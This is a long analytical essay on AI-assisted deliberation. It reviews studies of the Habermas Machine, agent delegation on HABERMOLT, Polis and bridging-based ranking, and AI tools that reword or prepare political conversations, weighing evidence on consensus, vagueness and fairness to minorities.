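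*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in place of people. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks other agents' proposals, often while the user is away. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from these rankings. The researchers compared this with nine other ways of producing a statement and found a trade-off between statements that participants would recognise as their own and statements specific enough for a policymaker to act on.

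The size of the trade-off is uncertain. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the statements from ten deliberations. Both rated the statements from a model asked to "be specific" as much more usable than those from the Schulze arrangement. The OpenAI judge rated the specific statements as far less representative of the participants. They won 26% of comparisons with a plain summary, while the Schulze statements won 62%. The Anthropic judge's ratings showed almost no trade-off, with figures of 87% and 93%.

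A more serious problem with delegation seems to be that agents write similar opinions for different users. Opinions that agents wrote from their general notes about a user were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, and in one discussion 36 of 54 began with the same four words. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. If the opinions are alike whatever users think, the group may look united before anyone has tried to find common ground.

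### Results from the experiments

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators, who were not professionals, received brief training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had no critique round, so the experiment didn't test how well they could revise their statements after hearing objections. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

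Critiques improved the machine's statements. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. People may like a text more once they have put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

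The discussions also changed what people thought. Participants rated their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high" before and after. In one of the main experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two experiments had similar results. A separate set of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups did not converge, so reading other people's views doesn't explain the change. The change may not depend on AI, since groups converged about as much in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

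In about 60% of cases, participants said their view had not changed. Yet in two thirds of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Participants must therefore have given both answers in at least a quarter of cases. Perhaps the machine put what these people already thought into better words, or wrote something broad enough to fit several views.

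### Fairness to the minority

In Tessler and colleagues' study, 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. These results don't support the paper's opening summary, where Tessler and colleagues write that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. The claim has spread to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a handbook chapter on AI and deliberation in which Sharoff (2026) lists fairness among the machine's advantages.

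Better evidence of fairness comes from an analysis of the texts. The researchers used software to convert each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then placed the texts on a line between "yes" and "no" answers to the question and calculated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority's side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The critiques therefore seem to have helped minorities, and the machine did not simply favour the majority.

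This measure reflects which side a text takes but ignores its reasons. A statement like V takes no side, so it would probably fall near the middle of the line. The calculation would then give the minority almost half the weight, even though V contains none of its arguments. The outside raters found the machine's statements informative, so most were presumably not as empty as V. But a rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could mean that the revised statements included more of the minority's case or that they avoided the question more.

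People's positions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. Some of the people who moved towards the majority may simply have been persuaded by a good argument.

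### What endorsement measures

Participants rated each group statement by answering whether they personally agreed with it. Someone might say yes because the statement expresses their view, or because they find nothing in it to object to. They might also think it records the discussion fairly, including the parts where they lost, which Tessler and colleagues call a form of "settled disagreement". The ratings can't distinguish these reasons, though they affect what the group can do next. A group whose members share the view expressed could go on to draft a policy, while a group that merely had no objections would probably split again at the first practical question.

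A researcher could separate them by asking each of five people who endorsed V whether it supports letting a woman with three months to live end her life with a doctor's help. If three say yes and two say no, the group has agreed on a sentence without agreeing on a position. A good translation has to pass the same test of new cases, though here the group is both speaker and hearer. A statement such as D would do better, because its endorsers should all predict that the group will split over the woman's request.

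### Nine topics in a citizens' assembly

The experiments give only limited evidence about clashes of value, partly because of how the questions were selected. A language model generated them from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a reasonable precaution with volunteers, but it also tends to remove disputes in which each side finds the other's view itself offensive, including many of the hardest value disagreements.

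The most useful evidence comes from a virtual citizens' assembly. A specialist organisation recruited 200 people to match the British population, and they discussed nine topics over three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The table sorts the topics by the kinds of dispute they mainly involve, which is a matter of judgement because most topics mix several kinds.

| Topic | Main kind of dispute | Change in opinion |
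|---|---|---|
| Reducing the prison population | Weight given to punishment, safety and reform; facts about reoffending | Support rose from 60% to 75% |
| Making asylum easier to obtain | Weight given to duties to strangers and control of borders | Support rose from 39% to 51% |
| Encouraging national pride | Weight given to loyalty; what "pride" includes | Support rose from 42% to 57% |
| Raising the minimum wage | Facts about jobs and prices; amounts | Support rose from 77% to 85% |
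| Reaching net zero emissions | Facts about costs and benefits; weight given to future people | Support rose from 75% to 80% |
| Free childcare from birth | Amounts; the roles of family and state | Opposition rose from 33% to 41%, but the shift was not statistically significant |
| The retirement age | Amounts; fairness between generations | No clear shift |
| The value of the internet | Mostly facts about its effects | No clear shift |
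| Brexit | Weight given to self-government and prosperity; identity | No change |

Opinion shifted on five of the nine topics. The changes were clearest on prisons and asylum, and Tessler and colleagues call the evidence for the other three more marginal. The largest shifts came on prisons, national pride and asylum, where people mostly disagree about how much weight to give different values. If mediation could change opinions only in factual disputes, one would expect the largest shifts on the minimum wage and the internet. People can evidently reconsider how they weigh values after an hour of private writing and reading.

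Brexit fits a different pattern. People weigh self-government against prosperity there too, but many had also come to identify as Leavers or Remainers, and people find it harder to reconsider views tied to their identity. But one topic isn't enough to establish this, and participants may have been tired of the subject after seven years.

None of the nine topics is a clash of principle like the one between Archbishop Moth and a strict defender of autonomy. Few people think the retirement age must never change, whatever the consequences. Some people have absolute views about asylum, but the assembly discussed whether to make it easier to obtain, which is a matter of degree. The results therefore support using such a system when people share values but weight them differently. Its usefulness in disputes about abortion or assisted dying is untested, and there it might not be able to go further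 than a statement like D without being misleading.

### The critics and the developers

Several critics deny that the experiments involved deliberation, which usually means exchanging reasons before forming a view or making a decision. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a 2025 conference paper, points out that participants only write opinions and rate statements, doing each twice and always alone, and never have to answer anyone who disagrees with them. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a similar complaint in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. Sætra thinks people come to understand each other's values through friction, and notes that the researchers didn't measure whether participants gained respect, trust or empathy for one another.

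In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues concede much of this. They write that private mediation largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it don't trust each other. But they argue that people may be more honest when they write privately, because they have no audience to please. Participants in the original experiments also reported that they often learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

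The critics are right that the experiments don't test mutual understanding, because feeling that one has learned about other viewpoints is weak evidence of understanding them. How much this matters depends on what the statement is for. A party drafting a manifesto can use a good text from members who have never met, but neighbours who have to live with a decision about a burial ground may need to hear from the families themselves.

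Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats agreement as necessary, so a discussion that showed people their positions were irreconcilable would count as a failure. On this reading, the machine misrepresents Habermas, for whom people must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by another critic, Volpe. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper contains an answer, though it doesn't discuss Palomo Hernández's paper. They write that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and can serve as the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

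A group statement can record a disagreement, but the system selects for endorsement, so such a statement wins only if members rank it above the alternatives. Developers could ensure that members have this option by requiring every set of drafts to include at least one that describes the disagreement. Improving the system would not settle whether politics should aim at consensus.

Some of the criticisms are less convincing. Palomo Hernández describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, but bases this on the 2022 predecessor, which maximised average predicted agreement. The 2024 system counts rankings, which can select a different statement from adding up agreement, as the invented election shows. The complaint that AI and a few designers set the agenda is true of the experiments, but Palomo Hernández accepts that groups could bring their own questions.

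The developers themselves warn that if the system combined the views of thousands of people and optimised for endorsement, it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". This concern is at least as serious as any their critics raise. As the invented election suggests, the more views a group contains, the harder it is for a specific statement to beat a vague one. The result would also be hard to check, because a reader can compare a statement with five opinions but not with a thousand, and might not notice if the model had made up some of the views in it.

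The proposed remedy is to work in stages. A town of 1,000 residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each writing a statement. The system would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But suppose 100 residents, a tenth of the town, share an objection and are spread one to a table. Each is outnumbered nine to one, and if the tables' statements leave the objection out, the later stages will never receive it. Models already represent minorities less well when they summarise a thousand comments at once, and working in stages could make this worse unless each table also passed on its members' unresolved objections.

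Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the system relies on people being sincere. Participants had little reason to lie, since nothing depended on the result. If a council planned to act on the statement, a resident who wanted a cheaper road might claim to oppose any road.

### Whether people would take part

All these results come from people who had agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked how the wider public would react. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent Germany's adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a public deliberation. The researchers had randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to human facilitators. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining and how good they expected the discussion to be.

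AI lowered interest by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both effects are small, but people were especially wary of AI summarising contributions and combining opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine does. They were much less wary of AI checking facts.

The reluctance behind this average came mostly from people who saw few benefits or large risks in AI. People who saw benefits, or thought that a machine could have a personality or a sense of morality, had little or no objection. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new inequality in political participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education or income.

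The respondents were judging a description, whereas the British participants had used the system and often said they liked it. Experience might win sceptics over, and attitudes may have changed since early 2025 as more people have come to use AI. But people usually decide whether to join a discussion before they have tried it. If those who distrust AI don't take part, everyone present could endorse a group statement that leaves out the sceptics' views, and the endorsement figures would not show that they were missing.

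## Finding statements that opposing camps both approve

The Habermas Machine writes a new text for each small group. When thousands of people take part, organisers can instead let participants write short statements and look for those that people on every side approve. Bridging-based ranking orders statements by how much approval they get from camps that usually disagree. A statement that a large camp supports and a small camp opposes ranks low, even if most participants voted for it.

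*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to YourView, an Australian policy forum that introduced it in 2012. Konya and colleagues used it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The stated aim is to increase trust and mutual understanding, but most systems measure only whether groups expected to disagree approve the same statement. People can do that without understanding each other any better, so high approval is only indirect evidence of success.

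### How Polis works

Polis, founded in 2014, is the best-known platform of this kind. An American non-profit called the Computational Democracy Project develops it, and Taiwan's government has used it frequently. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, describes the procedure:

1. The organisers set a topic, and participants write statements of up to 140 characters.
2. Other participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each statement they see. Nobody can reply.
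3. The software puts the votes in a matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0.
4. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, and the software uses these to place every participant on a map.
5. A clustering algorithm groups participants who voted alike.
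6. The software lists the statements that won the most agreement in each group, which Polis calls consensus comments.

No language model is involved in these steps. A small invented matrix for the relief road and the burial ground shows how they work:

| | "The high street has too much traffic." | "Build the road as planned." | "The graves must stay." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
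| Cal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dee | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Eve | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Finn | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The second and third columns separate Ana, Ben and Cal from Dee, Eve and Finn. The first column holds the only statement that both groups approve, which is also the only one that doesn't indicate where the road should go. This column hardly varies, so it has little influence on the map.

The calculation uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements. Colin Megill, one of the founders, has given two reasons for leaving out replies. One is that most people on social media read without writing, and voting takes little effort. The other is that votes without replies fit into a matrix, which machines analyse well. But participants can't ask what a statement means or explain why they rejected it. A vote against a proposal is recorded as −1 whether the voter thinks it goes too far or not far enough.

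### Two bridging formulas

The simplest formula for bridging is max-min agreement, which scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. Write *a*(*s*, *G*) for the share of people in group *G* who agree with statement *s*, and 𝒢 for the set of all the groups. The score is

*a*ₘᵢₙ(*s*, 𝒢) = min { *a*(*s*, *G*) : *G* ∈ 𝒢 }.

Suppose two camps are divided over racial preference in university admissions and vote on three statements:

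| Statement | Camp A agrees | Camp B agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone should be treated fairly." | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| "Universities should favour applicants from poor families, whatever their race." | 71% | 66% | 66% |
| "Universities should give some preference to black and Hispanic applicants." | 78% | 18% | 18% |

The size of the camps doesn't affect the score. If camp A had four times as many members as camp B, 66% of all participants would support racial preference and a referendum would adopt it, but it would still rank last on max-min agreement.

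Somebody has to choose the groups, for example by party, religion or age, unless the software derives them from the votes. With more groups, it is more likely that at least one will give a statement a low score. That score may be wrong, because people can't vote on every statement and some systems fill the gaps with predicted votes. Konya and colleagues worried that one bad prediction for a small subgroup could exclude a statement that both sides of the main divide approved, so they also used a second formula.

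It comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that lets users write notes adding context to posts. Roughly speaking, X shows a note to the public only if people on both sides of politics rate it as helpful. The software isn't told which side anyone is on. It predicts each vote as

*v̂*(*s*, *p*) ≈ *μ* + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ · *f*ₛ,

where

- *v̂*(*s*, *p*) is the predicted vote of person *p* on statement *s* (a real vote is 1 for agree or −1 for disagree, with "helpful" in place of "agree" on X);
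- *μ* is how readily people in general agree with statements in general;
- *i*ₚ is how much more readily than average this person agrees with anything;
- *i*ₛ is how much more agreement than average this statement gets, leaving sides out of account;
- *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ are the positions of the person and the statement on the main line of division.

The product of *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ raises the predicted vote when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. Each can also be a list of numbers, if people divide along several lines at once. The software adjusts all the values to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual votes, with a penalty on large values so that a few votes don't produce extreme estimates. Statements with a high *i*ₛ are the ones that draw approval from opposing camps.

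The admissions example fits the model if we ignore the penalty and assume the two camps are the same size. An approval rate of 92% means an average vote of 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. We set *μ* to 0.10 and every *i*ₚ to 0, with camp A at *f*ₚ = 1 and camp B at *f*ₚ = −1. The statement about fairness then has *i*ₛ = 0.72 and *f*ₛ = 0.02, which gives 0.10 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.84 for camp A and 0.80 for camp B. The statement about racial preference has *i*ₛ = −0.14 and *f*ₛ = 0.60, which gives 0.56 for camp A and −0.64 for camp B. The statement about poor families falls between them, with *i*ₛ = 0.27 and *f*ₛ = 0.05, so the order is the same as before.

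### Why the dispute drops out

Both formulas rank "everyone should be treated fairly" highest, but it is useless to an admissions office. Supporters of racial preference think fairness requires it, while opponents think fairness forbids it, so both camps can agree with the statement without conceding anything.

If a statement settles the dispute in one camp's favour, most of the other camp will reject it, so its max-min score will be below 50%. A threshold of 50% or more therefore excludes every such statement. The statements that pass are about something else, are vague enough for each camp to read in its own way, or describe an arrangement that both camps can accept. Only the last kind makes progress on the dispute. Where two principles are incompatible, as in parts of the assisted dying debate, no such arrangement exists.

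The statement about poor families is of that last kind. It calls for action by universities, and about two thirds of the less enthusiastic camp agree with it. But it ranks 24 points below the platitude, so a report that listed only the top statements might leave it out. Organisers could avoid this by setting a minimum level of approval and ranking the statements that meet it by how much they would decide. Readers could judge that by naming the policies each statement rules out. If they can't name any, the statement doesn't belong in a report on the dispute.

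It also matters what voters are asked. X's users judge whether a note is helpful to people reading a particular post, and a platitude would rarely pass. Asking the two camps whether a statement would help an admissions office decide, as well as whether they agree with it, might have a similar effect. It wouldn't make the camps agree on racial preference, but the fairness statement would lose its advantage.

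### Two rounds in Bowling Green

Residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, have used Polis twice. In 2018 the organisers asked what should change to make the city and the surrounding county a better place to live, work and spend time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* says 2,000 people took part, about 3% of the population, and claims that they found agreement on local issues despite politicians' efforts to divide them.

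Connor reprints the ten statements, out of 896, with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Five are requests for cheaper or better internet and cable services. Two are about traffic, one of which mentions Scottsville Road. Another is that officials with a connection to a project should abstain from voting on it, and one is a complaint that "Too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots". At least 95% of the people who took a position on a given statement agreed with it.

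These statements are specific, and a council could act on most of them, so a statement can win broad approval without being a platitude. But they leave out the national disputes that divide Americans. Residents who would argue about abortion can agree that their internet bills are too high. Such agreement was useful to Bowling Green, which had asked an open question about local life, but it is little evidence of what Polis can do for people whose values conflict.

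The second round, in 2025, was much larger. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, ran it with a local consultancy under the name "What Could BG Be?" and used AI to turn the results into a public report. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 residents submitted 3,940 ideas and voted on them more than a million times in a month. Jigsaw calls the exercise the largest town hall in American history. The average participant voted on only about 125 ideas, roughly 3% of the total, so the vote matrix was mostly empty. A typical idea still got some 250 votes, enough for a fair estimate of its overall support but not of its support in a small group.

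Planners preparing a new long-term plan for the county later sorted the ideas with a "Consensus Index", which measures how evenly support and opposition are spread across the clusters. It has three categories: ideas that people across the clusters like, ideas that they all dislike, and ideas that divide them. Agreement on what not to do is also common ground. For example, residents disliked the ideas of putting more billboards along the motorway and marketing their city as an "AI capital".

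Residents were divided over ideas such as high-rise towers and the details of how to pay for some housing programmes, and had mixed reactions to fluoride, nuclear energy and some surveillance tools. They agreed that the county needs more affordable homes, but agreed less on using rent regulation, mandates and taxes to get them. They supported services for homeless people more than punitive measures, and tended to react with mixed feelings or hostility to proposals on policing or schools that resembled national culture-war positions. Residents often agreed more on the goal than on who should pay or what the law should require.

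### We the People and its 27 ideals

The largest attempt to find shared values this way is "We the People", which the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, ran with Jigsaw for the 250th anniversary of American independence. The pollster Scott Rasmussen, who founded the institute in 2024, writes in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* that 2,409 people took part, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts.

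Power 107's *AI polling* describes a process that ran for just over five weeks in the autumn of 2025. Over three rounds, paid participants answered questions about freedom and equality in their own words and voted on one another's statements. They also reacted to historic texts. AI models, under human oversight, condensed the answers into 27 ideals, which Rasmussen presented as a declaration in April 2026. According to the project's website, most of the ideals have over 80% agreement.

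To be included, an ideal needed approval from participants representing at least two thirds of the districts. This is a weak bridging rule. Suppose a district counted as approving when at least three of its five participants did, and support was spread evenly across the country. An ideal with 60% support would then win about 68% of districts, which is enough. If Americans were split into two equal camps, that 60% could be everyone in one camp and a fifth of the other. The published levels of support are higher than this minimum. With two equal camps, 80% support overall means that at least 60% of the less supportive camp approved.

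The ideal with the widest support adapts Martin Luther King's line about "the content of our character, not … the color of our skin". Rasmussen said it was the only one that no district opposed. People who approve it can still disagree about whether a university should consider race when choosing between applicants. Opponents of racial preference take the sentence literally, as a ban on considering race. Supporters can take it as a description of the society they hope to reach, and argue that a university can't judge an applicant's character without knowing what obstacles they faced because of racism. Some people probably also approved the line because they recognised it and admire King.

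The sentence isn't quite neutral, since its literal reading favours opponents of racial preferences. If a legislator cited the vote as a mandate to abolish those preferences, many people who had approved the ideal would feel tricked. A vague statement causes little trouble as a slogan, but people may later use it to justify a policy its supporters never discussed.

Four of the other published ideals leave similar room:

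| Ideal | A live dispute | How both sides can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Our Creator gave us rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness | Abortion | One side applies the right to life to the fetus, and the other applies the right to liberty to the woman |
| People have basic rights that the government did not give and cannot remove | Gun control | They disagree about which guns, if any, the basic rights cover |
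| Freedom is the power to choose and to control one's own life | Assisted dying | Supporters apply it to the choice to die, and opponents hold that no one may authorise their own killing |
| The law "should apply to everyone in the same way" | Religious exemptions from vaccine mandates | One side sees the exemption as special treatment, and the other thinks a mandate already treats a faith that forbids vaccines differently |

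The definition of equality is more substantive. Under it, everyone should have the same opportunity to succeed through their own efforts, "not a guarantee of the same results". Anyone who thinks justice requires roughly equal incomes, or wants each profession to match the country's racial make-up, has to reject it. The definition therefore favours one side of a real dispute about values, although it does not specify how much a government must spend on schools, or take from inheritances, to make opportunities equal. A process of this kind can evidently produce a statement that excludes a position, though few Americans may hold the position excluded here.

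At the unveiling, a woman in the audience asked where the participants would stand on gun control, immigration and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Rasmussen replied that people had at first doubted they would find common ground and "were shocked at how much" they found. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer her question. The declaration is also weak support for Rasmussen's claim that America is a "10-10-80 nation", with a tenth at each extreme and 80% in between, because people who agree on 27 ideals may still split evenly on every law those ideals might guide. Rasmussen has a forthcoming book arguing that a small elite rejects the founding ideals, and Townhall published the claim that the results broadly confirm this argument.

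Ordinary polls find the same agreement without any discussion. In Napolitan News Service's *Almost All Voters Believe in American Ideals* (2026), 98% of 1,000 registered voters agreed with the ideal of applying the law equally, and 91% with the ideal of rights from a Creator. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Americans say that believing in freedom, justice and equality is important to being an American, but only 36% say the same of one way of acting on those ideals, protesting against actions one thinks are wrong.

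People who share the ideals also disagree about whether the country lives up to them. According to UMass Amherst, 80% of Republicans say that the United States has achieved its founding ideals, while Democrats are more divided. Someone who thinks the country has achieved its ideals will see less reason to change the law than someone who thinks it has not. In an AP-NORC poll (2026), Americans were most likely to name freedom as what unites them and political values as what divides them. Freedom is itself a political value, so perhaps they agree on the word but disagree about what follows from it.

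### Connor's "illusions of consensus"

Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus", especially when its developers add language models. In Connor's view, people form opinions in relation to others and to their circumstances, but Polis starts with votes on isolated sentences. Its developers also talk as if consensus already existed and the software just had to find it. Christopher Small, another founder, told an audience of programmers that removing the "backroom dealings and horse trading" from politics exposes ideas that can bring the sides together. Connor replies that struggles over power and money are part of what democracy is for, and that treating them as a distraction makes it harder for people to press their claims.

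Her best evidence comes from an experiment that the Computational Democracy Project published in 2023. Its researchers had Anthropic's model Claude sort and summarise the comments from Bowling Green's first round, then asked it to write new comments that were likely to win consensus. Claude wrote six, including "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community" and "Our differences make us stronger". None mentioned a specific street, company or official. Residents had complained about developers, price-gouging and conflicts of interest, and Claude left out all three. It also often wrote that "we" should act, although residents had mostly wanted the local authorities to do so.

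The experiment shows how a model can turn a complaint into a platitude, but not that anyone would have been fooled, because residents never saw the six comments. They might have found them as empty as Connor does. Claude also worked from its own summary, which already omitted the names of streets and companies. A current model that read the original comments, with instructions to keep names and demands, would probably do much better. That would fix the writing, but asking a model for whatever will win the most agreement would still favour leaving out anything that someone might reject.

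Connor's evidence also weakens the charge against Polis itself. The residents' ten most popular statements, which came from the same conversation without a language model, criticise developers, cable companies and officials quite sharply. Voting across camps did not hide those conflicts, because nearly everyone who voted was on the same side.

Connor's other case is a civic association in a small Dutch city near Amsterdam, which tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, wrote that the software had identified consensus although there were "no substantive connections between the statements". He thinks people can reach consensus only by discussing an issue in person, and the association has been working on its own alternative. It also worried about data protection because Polis is American. One trial is little evidence of how often this happens, and Connor found no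 other public criticism like it.

However, his objection has a mathematical side, because a list of popular statements may not describe anyone's position. If five statements each win 80% approval, every participant may have rejected exactly one of them, so that nobody accepts the whole list. The same can happen with ten statements at 90%. Real votes are rarely so evenly scattered, because people who reject one popular statement tend to reject others, but the approval rates alone can't rule it out. The popular statements may also conflict, as when residents want better roads and lower taxes. Organisers could check for the first problem by reporting how many people approved the entire list. Resolving the second requires people to choose between the statements, which is roughly why de la Rive Box wanted a discussion.

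### False beliefs and maps of division

Defenders of these systems can reply that even a bland statement is informative if people believed their opponents would reject it. The surveys of misperception found that partisans often misjudge each other's views, and someone who thinks the other party despises equality can learn from a 90% approval rate.

The organisers of We the People report results that fit this reply. The share of participants who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% to 68%, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* (2026). In Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, nearly 80% said they better understood other people's points of view, even where they disagreed. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports that participants spent 2,700 hours in the conversation, a little over an hour each,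 and that 94% felt represented. These percentages reflect participants' own impressions after a paid exercise and come from the groups that ran it, so they are weak evidence of real understanding.

Pointing out shared ideals may also do little to correct misperceptions, because many people already see common ground. Brookings' *The civic consensus beneath America's political divide* reports that 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans believe Americans have more in common than divides them. Errors about particular policies matter more. For example, Democrats underestimate Republican support for environmentally friendly products.

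Organisers could measure this directly by asking people to guess how the other camp will vote before showing them the result. If camp A expects 30% of camp B to support extra help for applicants from poor families, and 66% do, then publishing the figure corrects an error of 36 points. Publishing the vote on "Everyone should be treated fairly" would correct a much smaller error for anyone who already expected most opponents to agree. Organisers could then rank the statements that both camps approve by the size of the error, which would favour surprising agreement over obvious agreement. They could also ask people to guess again a month later to test whether their guesses had improved.

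The other reply is that Polis maps division as well as agreement. The same votes identify the consensus comments, the clusters of voters and the statements that divide those clusters, so organisers can publish the disagreements alongside the agreement, as Bowling Green's planners did with their index. A council can learn from the index that it can go ahead with more varied housing but should expect an argument over rent regulation. This answers much of Connor's complaint about hiding conflict, as long as the divisive statements get as much prominence as the popular ones. The declaration of 27 ideals gives readers only the agreement, although the Napolitan Institute acknowledges that the conversation covered a wide range of opinions and included a small minority who rejected freedom and equality.

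A map of votes shows where people disagree but not why. One resident may oppose fluoride in the water because they doubt it is safe, another because it costs money, and a third because they believe nobody should medicate them without consent. Evidence might change the first resident's mind, and a cheaper scheme might change the second's, but the third would object to any scheme. All three appear on the map as −1, and since Polis allows no replies, their neighbours would have to talk to them elsewhere to learn which objection each one holds.

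## AI help in conversations with an opponent

Many people avoid political conversations with opponents, even though the simplest way to learn why a neighbour opposes fluoride is to ask. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* measured this aversion in 608 American partisans, who made a series of choices between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for a period of time. On average, participants offered a conversation with a live member of the other party found the prospect as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death. For those offered an AI model playing a typical opponent, the figure was 5.06 minutes.

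Language models can help with these conversations by rewording messages, preparing people beforehand, playing the opponent or mediating. Any of these might change people's positions, their hostility towards the other side, or their understanding of what the other side thinks and why. One can change without the others. For example, a supporter of assisted dying might stop despising people who oppose it without learning their reasons, or might learn exactly what those reasons are and despise those people more.

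### Rewording messages during a chat

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested a rewording tool on 1,574 people. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat, and in randomly chosen pairs, one person had help from GPT-3. On every other turn, the software held back that person's message and offered three new versions. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could legitimately see things differently, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

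If someone types, "Banning rifles punishes people who've done nothing wrong," an AI might reword this as, "I can see you care a lot about safety. I just worry that a ban would punish people who've done nothing wrong."

People whose partners had the tool rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for quality, which mainly meant feeling understood and respected. They also became more willing to respect people who disagreed with them about guns, an attitude that Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity. This willingness rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 in chats long enough for four rounds of suggestions, though fewer than half the participants had chats that long. The people using the tool didn't think their conversations were better, but their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount. Views on gun policy moved no more than in chats without the tool. The researchers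 found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

The researchers checked that the rewording left the topics of the messages unchanged, but a message can become less firm without changing topic. The reworded messages contained more hedges, and "I just worry that" makes an objection of principle sound like a passing doubt. The writer can at least read the new wording and refuse it before the message is sent, a safeguard that most AI summaries lack.

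People can also feel understood when they haven't been. A writer can click on the suggested reply "So you're saying a gun keeps your family safe" without thinking about the point. The experiment didn't test whether either person could explain the other's view afterwards.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views, without necessarily agreeing or conceding anything. The paper reviews evidence that receptive speakers make opponents more willing to work with them and less likely to escalate a conflict. It also cites experiments with chatbots, including *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), in which bots used different styles to argue against 1,035 people's most polarised views. Bots that listened actively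 and spoke receptively could reduce hostility and make people more willing to talk to opponents.

A later experiment with message suggestions also looked at whom people chose to talk to. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, put 711 Americans in small chat rooms to discuss divisive topics over four short rounds, and let them change rooms. Some participants got suggestions based only on their own stance, and their rooms stayed about as divided by opinion as before. Others got suggestions that also took account of what the rest of the room thought, and their rooms became more mixed, even though many people used few or none of the suggestions.

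Written advice to communicate in the same way had no detectable effect on the mix of opinions. This suggests people need help while they write, but Huq and colleagues tested the advice in May 2026, most of a year after the main experiment, so the comparison is weaker than one between groups assigned at the same time. The main result should still concern designers of ordinary writing assistants, which usually help users express their own stance, because that kind of help did nothing to keep opponents talking in this experiment.

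### Preparing for a discussion

An AI model can also help before people meet the other side. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of spending the seven minutes before a group discussion. Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All 1,173 participants then discussed a policy by text in 391 groups of three. The topics were federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and live facial recognition by the police.

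The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. It helped people state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how someone on the other side might reason. When they asked for facts, it told them to look the answer up.

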